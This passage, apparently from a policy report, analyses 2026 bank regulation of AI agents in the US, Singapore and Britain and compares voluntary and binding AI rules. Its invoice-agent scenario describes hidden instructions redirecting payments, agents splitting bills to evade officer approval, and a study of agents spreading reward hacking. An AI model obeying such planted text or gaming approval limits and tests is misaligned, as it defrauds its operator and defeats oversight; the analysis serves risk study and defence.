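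Larger banks got more latitude and can now judge a model's importance by its purpose and its exposure (how much business depends on it). If a $50 billion bank used the bakery formula for only a few million dollars of loans, it might decide that the formula was immaterial and only record it and monitor its performance. Banks were previously advised to review each model at least once a year, but the schedule now depends on the model. A bank with an urgent business need can also use a model before validating it, provided it takes more care in the meantime.

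The agencies' promise not to criticise banks for non-compliance was less of a break than it looks, since a footnote cited existing regulations on the role of guidance. SR 11-7 did have an ambiguous status, because GAO had concluded that it was a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress. But the Act also covers many non-binding statements, so GAO's finding is weak evidence of how hard examiners pressed banks. Still, a validator who wants money for more testing now has to explain why, when the regulators have promised in writing not to criticise the bank for skipping it.

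### Footnote 3

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI in the guidance's third footnote, explaining in one sentence that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". They added that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. This advice is nearly circular, because the quality of the controls then depends on how well the bank is already run, and a badly run bank can follow the advice and still choose poor ones.

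The exclusion had a reasonable technical basis. SR 11-7 assumed that each model had an owner, an independent validator and thresholds for acceptable performance. When several agents work on one loan, the output of one becomes the input of the next, and it is harder to tell which agent's error caused a loss. American Banker cites a finding by Galileo AI that one compromised agent corrupted 87% of later decisions within four hours. Galileo sells tools for monitoring AI, so the figure needs caution, but the mechanism is plausible, and testing each agent separately would miss it.

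The American Bankers Association, the industry's main trade group, welcomed the guidance as making room for responsible innovation. The commentary in American Banker agreed that the old framework didn't fit language models but criticized the agencies for removing it without replacing it.

### The 201 days

In April the OCC announced that the agencies planned to ask the public for information on model risk "in the near future", with particular attention to generative and agentic AI, but they set no date.

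On 7 May, twenty days after the exclusion, the OCC published a risk report that described AI as "significantly transforming" the cyber threats to banks, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* (2026). Much of the warning concerned criminals who use AI, and the agency could describe that danger without contradicting its decision not to advise banks on their own AI systems. But an attack on a bank's AI agent involves both a cyber threat and the bank's own system.

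Without waiting for written guidance, American regulators asked banks how they used advanced AI models, what limits they placed on them and how they monitored them, Schroeder (2026) reported for Reuters in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*. On 13 October, Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, cited six people familiar with the matter who said banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks. Private questions can be as searching as published ones, but a bank learns what examiners care about only when they ask, and customers never learn it.

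State regulators published their questions first, in a playbook that their umbrella group had released by 16 September, 152 days after the exclusion. State examiners may use the playbook, which also contains documents and risk tiers, when they examine AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026), so the playbook could reach far more banks than anything the OCC writes, although the OCC oversees many of the largest. The playbook covers generative AI, which the federal guidance leaves out (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026). In November state regulators were making AI part of routine examinations of banks and other financial firms (PYMNTS, *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process*, 2026).

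A week after the playbook appeared, attorneys general warned Congress that AI threatened the financial system. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, described them as wanting Congress to take the opposite approach from the federal agencies, which had spent the year excluding agents from their guidance. The next day Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) that examiners should use the tools they already had, which could make sure these systems operate safely even without new rules.

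### A guide for examiners

The OCC issued its framework on 4 November 2026 as Bulletin 2026-54. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) presents it as support for examiners who evaluate how banks use AI in ordinary business. James Gallagher, the OCC's chief national bank examiner, signed both this bulletin and the April one. The framework has sixteen components under six pillars. The right-hand column below applies each component to the bank's lending agent.

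| Pillar | What it covers | The bakery's loan |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | The actions the system may take | The agent may request papers and release up to $20,000, but may not change an account number |
| **Risk** | The consequences if an output or action is wrong | The bank may not recover a wrong payment |
| **Control** | Ways to prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | An officer approves the payment first |
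| **Oversight** | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | The bank names a manager who answers for the agent |
| **Resilience** | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from failures | Staff can suspend the agent and process loans by hand |
| **Assurance** | Evidence that the controls still work | An auditor tests the agent with a forged invoice |

The OCC also offers an illustrative method for sorting systems into risk tiers. A bank's classification may depend on the potential consequences, the degree of human oversight, and "transfer of agency", roughly how far the bank has handed decisions and actions over to the software. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. The simple agent would fall outside SR 26-2, because fixed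 rules aren't a model and agents are out of scope. MAS's draft guidelines, by contrast, made complexity one of the three factors that determine a system's rating, so a bank operating in both countries might rate the same drafting tool higher in Singapore.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists several details that suit agents. A bank may treat the breadth of an agent's permissions as part of what an attacker can exploit. It may monitor for rare events that cause serious harm as well as for average performance, and its plans for failures may cover outside agents that reach the bank through its own channels, such as an agent acting for the baker. The framework also describes a human on the loop, a term close to Singapore's "over the loop", as someone with the "practical ability to intervene" as well as the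 authority. An officer watching thousands of payments an hour would have the authority to intervene but not the practical ability.

Almost every recommendation in the OCC's framework uses "may" or "could". The OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the document or intend it to create new expectations, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and a bank need not set a separate limit on how much AI risk it will accept.

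Whether the framework sets expectations is partly a matter of definition, because a published examiners' guide shows banks what the regulator may look for. Schroeder says banks typically comply closely with such documents even though they aren't binding. The disclaimer still has some effect, because an examiner can't cite a missing record as a breach when the OCC has only said that a bank "may" keep one. Banks will probably prepare answers to the examiners' questions but resist any suggestion that a particular answer is required.

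The OCC uses the administration's term for AI, "Super Intelligence", which researchers usually reserve for systems far more capable than people. The legal definition behind the term covers systems that make predictions, so even the bakery's credit score could count. The OCC addresses this breadth in a footnote, explaining that its April principles apply to non-generative, non-agentic systems and that the new framework is more applicable to the rest. It discloses in another footnote that it used AI to help prepare the framework and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.

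### Which mode of change

The case contains all four modes of gradual change, and one step that none of them describes well.

| Step | Period | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and examiners apply SR 11-7 to newer AI | To April 2026 | Conversion |
| The agencies replace SR 11-7 for predictive models | 17 April 2026 | Displacement |
| Footnote 3 excludes generative and agentic AI | 17 April 2026 | Removal without replacement |
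| The exclusion stays while banks deploy more AI | From 17 April 2026 | Drift |
| State regulators publish their playbook | September 2026 | Layering by another authority |
| The OCC publishes its examiner framework | 4 November 2026 | Layering, with some conversion |

Displacement describes what happened to credit scores, because the agencies replaced one set of principles with another. It doesn't describe what happened to language models, which lost whatever coverage SR 11-7 had given them without a replacement. Drift describes the months after 17 April, when the text stayed the same and the activity outside it grew, but not the agencies' deliberate choice on the day itself. The OCC acknowledged in November that banks were continuing to deploy AI for uses nobody had contemplated. A Deloitte report cited by American Banker found that close to three-quarters of companies planned to deploy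 autonomous agents within two years, while 21% had a mature way of governing them. Those are plans across many industries, so they are only a rough guide to banks.

The state playbook resembles the pattern that Galvin and Hacker found in American social policy, where people blocked in one venue moved to another. State regulators didn't need the federal agencies' agreement. The OCC could also instruct its own examiners without the other two agencies, which may explain why it added a document instead of reopening the joint text. That document also involves conversion, since the OCC suggests that certain model risk principles may be instructive for generative and agentic systems, with the frequency and independence of validation adapted to how fast a system changes. Some of the ideas that the agencies withdrew from these systems in April returned in November as suggestions.

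### Is an open exclusion better than silence?

If the agencies had said nothing about generative AI, banks would have had to decide for themselves whether a language model was a model. A bank's validators could then have argued that the tool that summarises accounts needed independent testing, and the head of lending could have disagreed. Footnote 3 strengthens the head of lending's case by putting the tool officially out of scope, which takes away some of the influence that validators need for effective challenge.

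The exclusion also treats tools for the same task differently. If the bank replaces its credit formula with a language model that reads the bakery's accounts and reports an 8.3% probability of default, the estimate serves the same purpose and can do the same harm. SR 26-2 covers the formula, which anyone can inspect, but not the language model, which may give a different answer tomorrow. A bank that finds validation expensive therefore has an incentive to choose the less predictable tool, though only a small one, because banks face no criticism under SR 26-2 in either case.

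Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, understood the regulators to mean that rapid progress makes definitive guidance impractical. That is a good reason to avoid detailed tests, which could be out of date when a supplier next updates its model, but a poor reason to have no guidance at all. In November the OCC again described these systems as novel and rapidly evolving, but this time concluded that it should issue a framework and update it regularly. Consequence, transfer of agency and human oversight don't depend on how a particular model works, so the agency could have named them in April. Months of questioning banks may have improved the framework, but the agencies could still have kept two of SR 11-7's simpler practices, an inventory and independent challenge, for generative and agentic systems while they learned.

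Many commentators replied that the general duties still applied. Stanley wrote that banks had to address the risks regardless, and American Banker warned that examiners would go on asking about monitoring and effective challenge. They are legally correct, since SR 26-2 preserves the power to act against unsafe or unsound practices. But a general duty works best against failures large enough to threaten the bank. On 27 August the OCC (2026) announced a joint rule with the FDIC on such practices, along with changes to focus supervisors on the most significant risks and violations. One wrong $20,000 payment is unlikely to qualify, and refusing the baker a loan because of an invented turnover figure costs the bank almost nothing. Lending law may protect the baker after such a refusal, if the baker can find out what happened.

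Banks also have a financial reason to be careful. According to American Banker, suppliers' contracts cap liability at twelve months of fees, and since January insurers have been able to use standard clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. A bank that can't pass on its losses has good reason to limit what its agent can pay out, though again such limits protect the bank's money better than they protect the applicant.

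The best argument for excluding these systems openly is that other people can see the gap, which makes it easier to fill. The derivatives dealers' reporting framework of the 1990s omitted credit default swaps from its list of products without saying so, which left critics no specific text to object to. Footnote 3 gave state regulators, attorneys general and commentators something specific to answer, and within about five months the states had published a playbook that covered generative AI, though some of them might have acted anyway. The old text also fitted language models so badly that keeping it would have protected applicants only a little.

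An open exclusion therefore seems better than silence, but worse than an exclusion with an end date. The agencies could have made footnote 3 lapse after a year unless they renewed it with reasons, which would have forced them to reconsider it by April 2027. Instead the footnote has no expiry date, and a bank examined by the Federal Reserve or the FDIC can't rely on the OCC's framework to predict what its examiners will ask.

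## Which risks of AI agents the guidance covers at the end of 2026

By November 2026, regulators in both Singapore and the United States had published something about AI agents in banks, but the number of texts doesn't show which risks they cover. Two groups of researchers examined coverage more closely in 2026. Both found few rules for agents, but neither worked through what would happen at a particular bank.

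### Two attempts to measure coverage

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, October 2026) scores how far six sets of rules reach into an AI system. Four come from the governments of the European Union, India, China, and the United States (federal and state). The other two are voluntary. They are NIST's AI framework with its generative profile, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

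The researchers divided a system into eight layers and scored each set of rules from 0 to 3 on each layer. A 0 means that no provision covers the layer, a 1 that only voluntary guidance or an indirect provision does, a 2 that a general duty does, and a 3 that a specific, enforceable duty does. The average was 1.9 for the four layers they call classical and 1.0 for the four they call agentic. On the agent layer, which includes how one agent passes authority to another, four of the six sets of rules scored 0.

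Their running example is diagnostic software in an Indian clinic that can order a follow-up test by itself. The software could comply with every rule that applies to it and still book the test after retrieving a note of the patient's refusal.

The scoring has faults. Voluntary guidance should get at most 1 on the researchers' own scale, but they gave NIST's framework 3 for both the model and its output, which gives it the highest total of the six, ahead of the AI Act. They also gave NIST 1 for mentioning agents but gave China 0, although a Chinese framework also names agents as a risk. If China had received 1, three of the six would score zero on the agent layer instead of four.

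The table sets the published averages beside a recalculation that limits the two voluntary texts to a score of 1.

| Layer | Published average | Average with voluntary texts limited to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Retrieval | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Model | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Output | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| **All classical layers** | **1.9** | **1.5** |
| Memory | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Agent | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Action | 0.8 | 0.8 |
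| Feedback | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| **All agentic layers** | **1.0** | **0.9** |

The gap between the two groups narrows from 0.9 to 0.7 points. The feedback layer also raises the agentic average, because it covers monitoring and retraining, which regulators already cared about for predictive systems. The memory, agent and action layers average only 0.7. The finding that rules barely reach the agent layer therefore looks sound, although the exact numbers are one team's judgements, the team left out Singapore, and no firm is subject to the average of six sets of rules.

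*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, July 2026) described Singapore's framework for agents as apparently the only dedicated one, with nothing comparable from the European Union or the United States. Raji and Bashir narrowed more than 3,000 search results to 21 peer-reviewed papers, only one of which they classed as empirical. Their search stopped at 2025, so none of those papers could assess Singapore's framework, which was published in January 2026. Their claim about the United States also needs updating, since the OCC issued its framework for examiners in November.

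### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose the bank that lends to the bakery also uses an agent to pay its own suppliers. (The numbers are again illustrative.) The bank has ordered 400 software licences at $40 a month each, or $16,000. The agent works in five steps:

1. It reads the invoice and picks out the amount and the account to pay.
2. It compares the invoice with the bank's order and its record of what arrived.
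3. If they differ, it writes to the supplier's own agent.
4. It pays any agreed amount up to $25,000. An officer must approve anything larger.
5. It marks the invoice as settled in a log.

This month the supplier bills for 460 licences, or $18,400. The supplier's agent explains that 60 users joined halfway through the month and offers to charge half price for them. The bank's agent agrees and pays $17,200, as a clerk probably would have.

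The same process can fail in at least four ways. The simplest is a **wrong payment**. The supplier sends a reminder, the agent mistakes it for a new invoice, and the bank pays $17,200 twice. Software that looks for repeated amounts could catch this, and the bank knows whom to ask for a refund.

In a case of **hijacked instructions**, a thief hides text in the invoice telling the agent that the supplier has changed banks. The agent then pays the right amount to the wrong account, so a check on the amount would not catch the theft. The bank would need to compare the account number with one it had confirmed separately, and to stop the agent from changing the confirmed number.

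A **harmful interaction between agents** could begin with a legitimate $40,000 bill from a supplier to a bank. The supplier's agent, built to get invoices paid quickly, proposes splitting it into two bills of $20,000. The bank's agent, whose task is to clear invoices, accepts. Each payment is below the limit for review by an officer, so no officer sees either one. If the supplier later overcharges, splitting the bill will hide that too. A check on each payment would miss the problem, but a monthly limit on total payments to one supplier would catch it.

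**Correlated failure** happens when many banks depend on the same model. Suppose an update makes it read the European amount 1.250 as one and a quarter instead of 1,250. Every bank that uses the model then pays its European suppliers a thousandth of what it owes them, on the same morning. If five banks each had an independent 2% chance of such an error on a given day, all five would make it on about three days in a billion. If a faulty shared update were the only cause, all five would make it on 2% of days. Each bank's own risk is the same in both cases, so a bank that assessed only itself would not detect the correlation.

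### Agents that change in company

An agent that behaved well in testing might still split an invoice to avoid an approval limit. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. It reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents.

Each agent had to write code for a programming problem, and one of the tests for the code was wrong. An agent could honestly report the bad test or hand in correct code that failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the bad test, so Vaid counted that as cheating. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 that shared a file of each teammate's previous submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated.

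Vaid traced that first increase to one sentence in the team instructions, not to teamwork itself. The sentence told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Single agents given the same sentence and an empty file cheated in 30 of 68 cases (44%).

Evidence suggests that agents influence one another. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

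In the bank's setup, the rule that payments under $25,000 go through resembles the sentence about visible tests, and the log of settled invoices resembles the shared file. If one agent splits an invoice and the log shows both halves as settled, other agents that read the log have an example to copy. Blocking the payments might not prevent copying if the attempt stays in the log. Vaid's rates won't transfer directly, because writing code differs from paying invoices and Vaid planted a faulty test in every problem. But the experiments undermine the practice of testing one agent alone and then running a hundred copies that can see each other's work.

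Agents can cause harm together without seeing each other's work. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) reviews research by Dou and colleagues on simulated trading agents that learn from rewards. The agents kept their profits above the competitive level without any agreement, communication or intent.

Markets have produced correlated failures without AI. In August 2007, one or more large investment funds that traded on statistical models were forced to sell, which caused losses at similar funds with no formal connection to them. In Aldridge and Krawciw's simulation of the same mechanism with two trading agents, the risk that both suffered large losses together rose from 39.2% to 79.3%. They invented all the data, so the simulation shows how crowding works but not how likely it is.

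### Can someone always be answerable?

After the agents split the invoice, the bank would ask who was responsible. The clerk didn't choose the split, and neither agent's developer foresaw it. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that in some groups of people and agents, no fair way of dividing responsibility among individuals exists. They set four conditions for a fair division:

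- **Attributability:** nobody is responsible for an outcome without having contributed to it.
- **Foreseeability:** nobody's responsibility exceeds what they could have predicted.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one participant bears more than a trivial share.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to the whole.

An agent's autonomy is defined here as the product of two numbers between 0 and 1, which measure how often the agent does things its supervisor would be unlikely to choose and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Under this definition, the four conditions provably can't all hold if people and agents influence each other in a loop and every agent's autonomy exceeds 1 − 1/n, where n is the size of the smallest such loop.

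The clerk might instruct the bank's agent, which negotiates with the supplier's agent, whose replies change what the clerk does next. That loop has three members, so the threshold is 0.67. Rough arithmetic explains the formula. If autonomy is 0.7, each member can answer for at most about 0.3 of the outcome, so together they can answer for only about 0.9 of it. More oversight doesn't help unless it also reduces autonomy.

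The proof depends on a simplified model, in which an agent's actions are a mixture of autonomous and human-directed ones and the human participants don't change their behaviour during the period studied. Tibebu and Shemtaga confirmed its predictions on 3,000 simulated groups, but they generated those groups from the same model.

The theorem's conditions also seem unlikely to hold at the bank. If only 5% of the agent's actions are ones the clerk would be unlikely to choose, the agent's autonomy score can't exceed 0.05, even if nobody watches it. That is well below 0.5, the lowest possible threshold. The theorem is about agents that regularly do what their supervisors wouldn't, and a bank would have other reasons to switch those off.

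Legal liability doesn't depend on the foreseeability condition. An employer can be liable for an employee's mistake that it couldn't have predicted, and MAS expects financial institutions to answer for AI that other companies supply. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that courts can hold several defendants jointly liable, and they favour such shared arrangements above the threshold. A regulator can therefore always name someone answerable. The theorem usefully raises the harder question of whether that person could have prevented the harm.

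### What other financial regulators added

In May 2026, officials of the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, questioned how much a human in the loop achieves. They suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more (Alexander 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). Five months later, however, the FSB asked for more human oversight of agents.

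Its final guidance of 15 October contains 12 voluntary practices, four on governing AI across an organisation and eight on managing it from design to use. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study in which a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files. The insurer found this hijacking risk before any harm occurred.

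The FSB strengthened its advice on agents after consulting on a draft in June. It now advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The FSB also dropped its advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents "do not reason like humans". That is an improvement, because a manager who thinks of the invoice agent as a junior clerk might wrongly expect it to find a hidden instruction suspicious.

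Approval works best when people have few decisions to make. The FSB's June draft described a large bank whose agent looks for new kinds of fraud and proposes rules to detect them. The bank's fraud team approves every rule before it takes effect. The agent has helped write or update three-quarters of the card fraud rules, and the bank credits it with contributing to a fall of more than 20% in fraud losses. Because one rule can screen millions of payments, each approval covers far more than an officer's approval of a single invoice.

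The draft also called its practices a "menu" and said they were not intended to create an international standard. GFMA, a trade association for large financial firms, welcomed the practices as a way to deal with novel risks (GFMA, 2026).

On 23 November, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for companies that develop or deploy agents. A firm and its senior managers stay responsible for compliance whether they build an AI system or buy it, according to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026). They should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has and which controls it needs, including in a crisis. A week later, the FCA gave examples of good and poor practice, as reported in *FCA says consumer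 control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026).

The FCA went further than MAS on agents that belong to customers. MAS advised consumers not to give agents their login details, while the FCA asked firms to work out how they would recognise a customer's agent, what the customer had allowed it to do, and whether to accept payments that it instructs. Firms would find this easier if agents had a standard form of identification, but the UK doesn't yet define agent identity, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, and the market's own standards may not work with one another. The bank's invoice agent has the same difficulty when it receives a message from something that presents itself as the supplier's agent.

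Hong Kong's guidance is more general. The FSB's draft cites the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's 2024 and 2025 texts as examples of regulators asking for strong governance, clear accountability and sound risk management, especially for important and risky uses. Those aims help establish who is responsible for the invoice agent, but not which control would stop a forged account number.

### Four risks under two sets of texts

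The table applies the coverage test to the invoice agent under the Singaporean and American texts. The dates are publication dates for voluntary texts and effective dates for the rest.

| Risk and country | Named? | Someone answerable? | Control? | Anyone checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong payment, Singapore** | Yes, January 2026 | Yes, the bank, under existing law | Yes: voluntary advice, January 2026; MAS expectations, October 2028 | Yes, MAS: governance from October 2027, controls from October 2028 |
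| **Wrong payment, United States** | Yes, November 2026 | Yes, the bank, under existing law | In part, as options, November 2026 | In part, OCC examiners, November 2026 |
| **Hijacked instructions, Singapore** | Yes, May 2024 | Yes, the bank, under existing law | Yes: voluntary advice, January 2026; MAS expectations, October 2028 | Yes, MAS, from October 2028 |
| **Hijacked instructions, United States** | Yes, July 2024 | Yes, the bank, under existing law | In part, as suggestions, July 2024 and November 2026 | In part, OCC examiners, November 2026 |
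| **Harmful interaction, Singapore** | In part, January 2026 | In part, each firm for its own agent | In part, limits on each agent, January 2026 | In part, MAS, for the bank's side, from October 2028 |
| **Harmful interaction, United States** | In part, November 2026 | In part, each firm for its own agent | In part, as options, November 2026 | In part, OCC examiners, for the bank's side |
| **Correlated failure, Singapore** | In part, as reliance on suppliers, October 2028 | In part, each bank for its own failure | In part, supplier controls, October 2028 | Not across banks |
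| **Correlated failure, United States** | Yes, July 2024 | In part, each bank for its own failure | In part, plans for failures, November 2026 | Not across banks |

Singapore's guidance deals with wrong payments and hijacked instructions better than American guidance does, but most of this advantage will come only when MAS's new expectations take effect, and none had by December 2026. At that point, Singaporean banks had more detailed advice than American banks but were equally free to ignore it, although MAS's supervisors could already ask questions. The OCC's framework has no start date because the OCC did not intend it to create expectations.

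American texts describe correlated failure more clearly. NIST warned in 2024 about many firms relying on one model, but it wrote for individual organisations, and a bank can do little about which models its competitors buy.

Both countries wrote their texts for one organisation at a time, so none of them fully addresses harmful interaction between agents. The OCC's framework mentions outside agents that reach a bank through its own channels, which would cover the supplier's agent, so a careful bank could restrict what its own agent may agree to. But no text makes the bank and the supplier jointly responsible for testing how their agents behave together, and the supplier has no bank examiner because it is a software company.

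### Do general duties fill the gaps?

Many regulators would reply that the table sets too high a standard for AI guidance, because firms already have duties that apply to any technology. The FCA doesn't plan extra regulations for AI and relies on existing frameworks, which it says mitigate many of the risks. Four British regulators, including the FCA, agree that agents fall within existing regimes, according to Financial Institutions News. UK Finance (2025), a trade body for banks, warned against introducing new regulation or guidance on agents too early, partly because regulators need to understand the technology first.

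This reply is convincing for a wrong payment. The bank loses its own money, so it has a strong incentive to look for duplicate payments. If the mistake harms a customer instead, existing law can often deal with it. A tribunal used existing law to hold Air Canada liable for what its chatbot told a customer.

The argument for relying on general duties is less convincing for hijacked instructions. A general duty to keep systems secure certainly applies, but a bank could take it seriously and still let its agent change a supplier's account number based on an invoice. Specific guidance helps the bank prevent the theft, while the general duty settles who pays afterwards.

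General duties can fail to prevent harmful interaction between agents even when every firm obeys them. Competition law usually requires an agreement or a shared understanding between firms, and Dou's trading agents raised their profits without either. The agents that split the invoice broke no instruction. Regulators could make each firm responsible for the foreseeable effects of its agent on other firms' agents, and Vaid's experiments would make it harder for a firm to argue that it could not have foreseen those effects.

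The reply is weakest on correlated failure. Forty banks could each have a sensible backup plan and still all depend on the same model, or on the same backup. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, Britain's Mills Review of AI in retail financial services described agents as shifting risk from harm within one firm towards harm across the system. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, took a similar view of existing rules, saying "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

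The FCA holds that existing frameworks are enough, but it has published a page on how they apply to agents, which suggests that general duties need explaining. In the terms of gradual change, the page adds a layer of guidance, but its substance is conversion, meaning that existing rules are applied to a new purpose. The FCA still left firms to decide whether to accept an agent's payment instructions.

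Firms also don't always turn general duties into working controls. Aldridge and Krawciw found that 24 of 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI reported a formal policy for governing it. They also report a LinkedIn poll in which 88% of finance professionals had no working framework for agents, but its respondents were self-selected, so the figure deserves little weight.

A supervisor could check for correlated failure without putting a new duty on firms, because it can see many banks. MAS expects institutions to keep an inventory of their AI. From October 2027, MAS could ask each institution to record which company's model runs each agent, then count how many banks would fail together. American regulators would find this harder, because the three agencies' joint guidance on models has excluded agents since April 2026.

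## Voluntary and binding rules compared on compliance and speed

The coverage test measures what guidance recommends, but firms can ignore those recommendations. Singapore's advice to limit an invoice agent's access, for example, does not protect a bank whose staff haven't read it. A fair comparison with binding law therefore has to consider how many firms follow the guidance, as well as how soon it appeared.

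### How many programmes have any enforcement

The broadest evidence is still Gutierrez and Marchant's database of 634 soft law programmes for AI, of which only about 30% publicly mention enforcement or implementation. Even that share is generous, because they counted mechanisms inside an organisation, such as a committee or a set of indicators, as well as those that rely on outsiders (Brookings, *How soft law is used in AI governance*).

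Governments and other public bodies created 36% of the 634 programmes and could have used their buying power to back them. But the word "procurement" appears in only 44 of the 634 (7%), according to The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (2022).

The database covers 2001 to 2019, and about 90% of the programmes date from its last three years, so some may have added enforcement later. It records what drafters wrote, which is only indirect evidence of what firms did.

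Evidence on Singapore is thinner. Hagemann, who admires the country's approach, wrote that its experience of implementing its frameworks had received very little attention, and his own paper gives no figures for uptake. The authorities have published examples of companies that use the frameworks, such as Grab, but they naturally pick good examples, so these can't show what share of companies use the frameworks.

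### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, including to test their models and protect them from theft. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

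Researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point only if they found enough evidence. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%.

The average is slightly too high because half of the companies don't make audio or image models, yet they received full marks for promising to label such content. Leaving those marks out lowers the average by about three points.

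The weakest area was the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be right, because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five met all three indicators, so the average cannot be above 21%. The next weakest area was encouraging outsiders to report flaws, at 34%.

A low score could mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing. Silence about the security of model weights is weak evidence of inaction, because a company has good reason not to describe its defences. Silence about rewards for reporting flaws is much stronger evidence, because a reward that nobody knows about attracts no reports.

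High scores are also hard to interpret because they don't show how the companies would have behaved without the commitments. For example, all 16 companies described what their models can do, but they would have done that anyway to sell the models.

Wang and colleagues also had trouble deciding what counted as keeping a promise. Two of them scored every item separately and agreed on 76%, which is only moderate agreement because random guessing would match on about half. Wang's team blamed vague wording, such as a commitment to "advancing privacy", and recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's business and publicly verifiable.

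### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page text that sets out four layers of checks on the companies, including outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight. President Trump called the accord "morally binding".

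The federal government adopted at least three voluntary measures on advanced AI in four months. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) explains that Executive Order 14409, issued in June, asked companies to submit unreleased models for government assessment up to 30 days before sharing them with trusted partners. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August the government and the leading companies agreed on a voluntary framework, which the government kept private. Smaller developers objected. Developers that haven't seen the framework can't follow it, and outsiders can't check what it covers.

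The accord at first had no deadlines. The White House published some on 3 December, after officials met the companies, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed them:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timeline for technical controls.
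- **By 31 January 2027**, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The controls should, among other things, stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

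These commitments are more precise than those of 2023, and anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But Stan notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies also set their own minimum standards. A board committee that meets on the last permitted day might be reviewing standards that are only a few hours old.

AI auditors could also lack an accepted standard for judging models, as the auditors of derivatives dealers did in the 1990s. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors. This is a good question, although Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who may provide it.

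The same companies' record gives some reason for hope. Five of the six signed the 2023 commitments and scored 71% on average. Microsoft and Amazon, which scored 73% and 67%, have not signed the accord.

Courts may decide whether companies face consequences for their public statements about safety. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI after several alleged cyberattacks involving its models. According to Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, the state alleges that OpenAI tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. If the claim about misleading the public succeeds, companies will have more reason to keep voluntary promises, and perhaps to word them vaguely.

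### The European Union's timetable

The AI Act is the main binding law to compare with these texts. The Commission proposed it in 2021, and it will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). Its duties start at different times.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
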